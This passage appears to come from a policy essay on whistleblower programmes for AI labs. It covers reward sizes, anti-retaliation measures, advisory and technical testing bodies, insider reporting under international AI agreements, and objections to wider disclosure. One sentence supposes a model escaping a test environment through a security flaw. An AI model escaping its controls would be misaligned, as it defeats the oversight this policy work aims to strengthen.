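Their conclusions about whistleblowers are cautious. They call clear protections a key way to learn more than developers choose to publish, and suggest that lawmakers consider protecting people who report risky conduct even when it breaks no law. They think that protecting contractors as well could improve accountability but would cost companies more. They deliberately leave out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although non-disclosure agreements constrained both DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand.

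The draft also suggested protecting people who report breaches of company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned that companies would have a reason to adopt weak policies if protection depended on a breach. The final version still uses a breach of company policy as its example, but does not require one for protection. California's SB 53 creates a milder form of the same problem, because employees have fewer broken commitments to report when a company's safety framework is vague.

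### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive, process and investigate tips about the whole industry. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Their ten recommendations cover five subjects:

- Pay informants a large share of the penalty, and set penalties high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law.
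- Ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website, and secure the office's own computers.
- Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
- Publicise the programme, build trust in it, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

The older cases support giving AI lab employees a trusted office where they can report concerns. At least 77% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample reported while they were still employed, whereas most of the AI researchers who have gone public did so after leaving. This difference may arise because internal reports at AI labs stay hidden, but a trusted office would still let current staff report while their knowledge is fresh. The case for adequate staffing is also strong, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's small team for sorting tips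 has little time for each one. The case for witness protection is weaker, because death threats are probably rarer than the famous cases suggest.

The size of the reward is harder to get right. US financial regulators pay informants 10–30% of the penalty. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, unless penalties are very large, because the informant may be giving up a lucrative career. The share must stay below 100%, or an employee and a company could agree to break the law, collect a reward larger than the penalty and split the difference.

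A percentage is worth little if the penalty is small. The largest civil penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If California paid informants 30% of it, they would get $300,000, which is about half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer. To offer the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk, the penalty would have to reach

$2 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $6.7 million.

Rewards are better suited to reports of AI chip smuggling, because export laws already define the offence. Bills described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* would create a programme to reward whistleblowers, including those who are not US citizens, for reporting illegal exports to China. Beri and Baker also propose visas for foreign informants, who may work in places such as a Taiwanese chip factory or a shipping office.

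Some have suggested that people such as auditors, who already have good reasons to look for wrongdoing, might not need the same rewards as other whistleblowers. That exception could do damage if applied to AI labs. Safety testers are also paid to find faults, but a lab can dismiss them for being too persistent, and they are the people most likely to have good evidence.

### Rewards where there is no fine

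A percentage scheme would pay nothing to someone who reports a lawful danger. A government could instead pay a fixed sum once experts had confirmed a factual claim. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting rewards to allegations that someone can independently confirm, to discourage false ones. Under that rule, the government would pay an employee for showing that a test environment has a security flaw, but not for predicting that a model will escape.

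None of the older cases tested such a payment, and Feldman and Lobel's surveys suggest that a token sum could discourage people. Protecting an insider's equity, which Sayidali and colleagues also urge, has fewer drawbacks because it would not require a fine, a fund or a judgement about how much a warning is worth.

### Advice before reporting

Dinesh Thakur had no lawyer when he first reported Ranbaxy. An AI employee may need advice even more, because it is often unclear whether a danger breaks any rule. Beri and Baker suggest that the AI office include a body that tells people whether they have reasonable cause to report. They also noticed that many whistleblowers were too distressed to make good decisions.

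Keeping the advisers separate from the investigators would be safer. An employee who asks the investigating office for advice has already told the government, and may lose control of what happens next. As an alternative, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, already lists lawyers who take AI cases without charge, according to its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026).

Trade secret law is also an obstacle, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence covers only reports of suspected violations of law. An employee worried about a lawful danger can describe it in general terms, but takes a risk by showing an adviser the test results. Congress could remove this obstacle by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

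### A body that can test the claim

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example that shows why an office needs technical staff. Suppose a lab's tests find that a model, after a little manipulation, is extremely effective at helping people make biological weapons. The lab releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. A lawyer can confirm that the tester is protected, but only someone with access to the model and knowledge of biology can say whether the tester is right.

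*Certified Safe* proposes a regulator that would agree a list of requirements with each developer, check the developer's experiments and build a private collection of its own tests. The regulator would need strict security because its staff would handle valuable secrets. Bullock and Arnold add that without a designated office, nobody in government may be responsible for passing a warning to the people who can act on it.

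The nuclear cases show that regulators need more than expertise. NRC engineers understood the warnings from Pollard and George Galatis and still let the reactors run. An AI agency that both approved models and investigated complaints about them would soon have its own decisions to defend. David Graham saw this problem at the FDA. Congress could avoid it by putting the people who test models outside the office that approves them.

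The science of testing is also immature. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill much more convincingly than it can show that it lacks one, so the testing body would be better at confirming warnings than at disproving them.

### Insiders and international agreements

If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would worry that the others were cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. Three rely on technology, such as security features built into AI chips, and still need a lot of research. Governments could start the other three much sooner: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

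In one proposed design, each country declares what its large computing centres are doing. Employees then make regular visits to a nearby building that foreign inspectors control, so their own government cannot block or alter what they say. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, which hides who has reported something. Employees use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work and say whether they are true. This makes partial knowledge less of a problem, because an engineer can notice that a declared figure is wrong without knowing about a secret project.

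The method relies on numbers. If each of *n* people who know about a violation has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and the 287 contributors to GPT-4, the result is 94%. If a government confines the secret to 20 people, the result falls to 18%. Even that may be too high, since a government would pick its most loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and expect that automation could also reduce the number of people who know what a lab is doing. The older cases offer little reassurance, because the insiders mostly faced companies rather than governments. I would treat insiders as a useful addition to technical checks in such an agreement, not a substitute for them.

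### Objections to wider disclosure

The most serious objection concerns leaks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring away one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments copy it.

Much of the most useful information in the older cases never had to be public. Wigand and Thakur helped the FDA largely by privately telling it where to look, and an AI employee could do the same without handing over a model or its code. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that companies would worry less about their secrets if the law protected only disclosures to a secure government office. But Galatis's regulator already knew what he told it and acted only after he went public, so the law should keep some protection for people whom the official channel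 has failed. Bommasani and colleagues would sensibly limit public disclosure, as computer security does, by publishing the general risk but giving the details of a weakness first to those who can fix it.

False alarms are a smaller problem as long as officials investigate before they punish. The NRC substantiates only about a fifth of the concerns it receives about reactors, and its programme still works. It cost far less to test the General Electric engineers' claim about core spray than it would have cost to close every reactor. Officials who regulate AI could likewise demand a quick test on modest evidence but require much more evidence before delaying a release.

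Wider disclosure might also make people inside a lab less frank. Engineers who expect their messages to leak may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may show test results to fewer people. Either would leave a lab less able to find its own mistakes. The older cases don't show how large this effect is, but companies also suppress awkward research for other reasons. Philip Morris, for example, closed DeNoble's laboratory ten years before he spoke publicly. Protecting only confidential reports of serious danger should limit the damage, since ordinary arguments and half-formed ideas would stay private.

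The last objection is that regular audits would work better than waiting for a brave individual. Audits happen on schedule, cover labs where nobody complains and don't require anyone to risk a career. Bommasani and colleagues add that independent evaluators bring far more people and a wider range of expertise than a company's own testers. But auditors see mainly what a company shows them, as FDA inspectors did at Ranbaxy until Thakur helped them. Employees and auditors each revealed fewer than one in five of the corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, so relying on either alone would have missed most of them.

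Auditors also need insiders' help when a lab can withdraw the auditors' access, and insiders need auditors to test what they report. But Beri and Baker warn that companies might cite a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits, and suggest introducing such a programme gradually.
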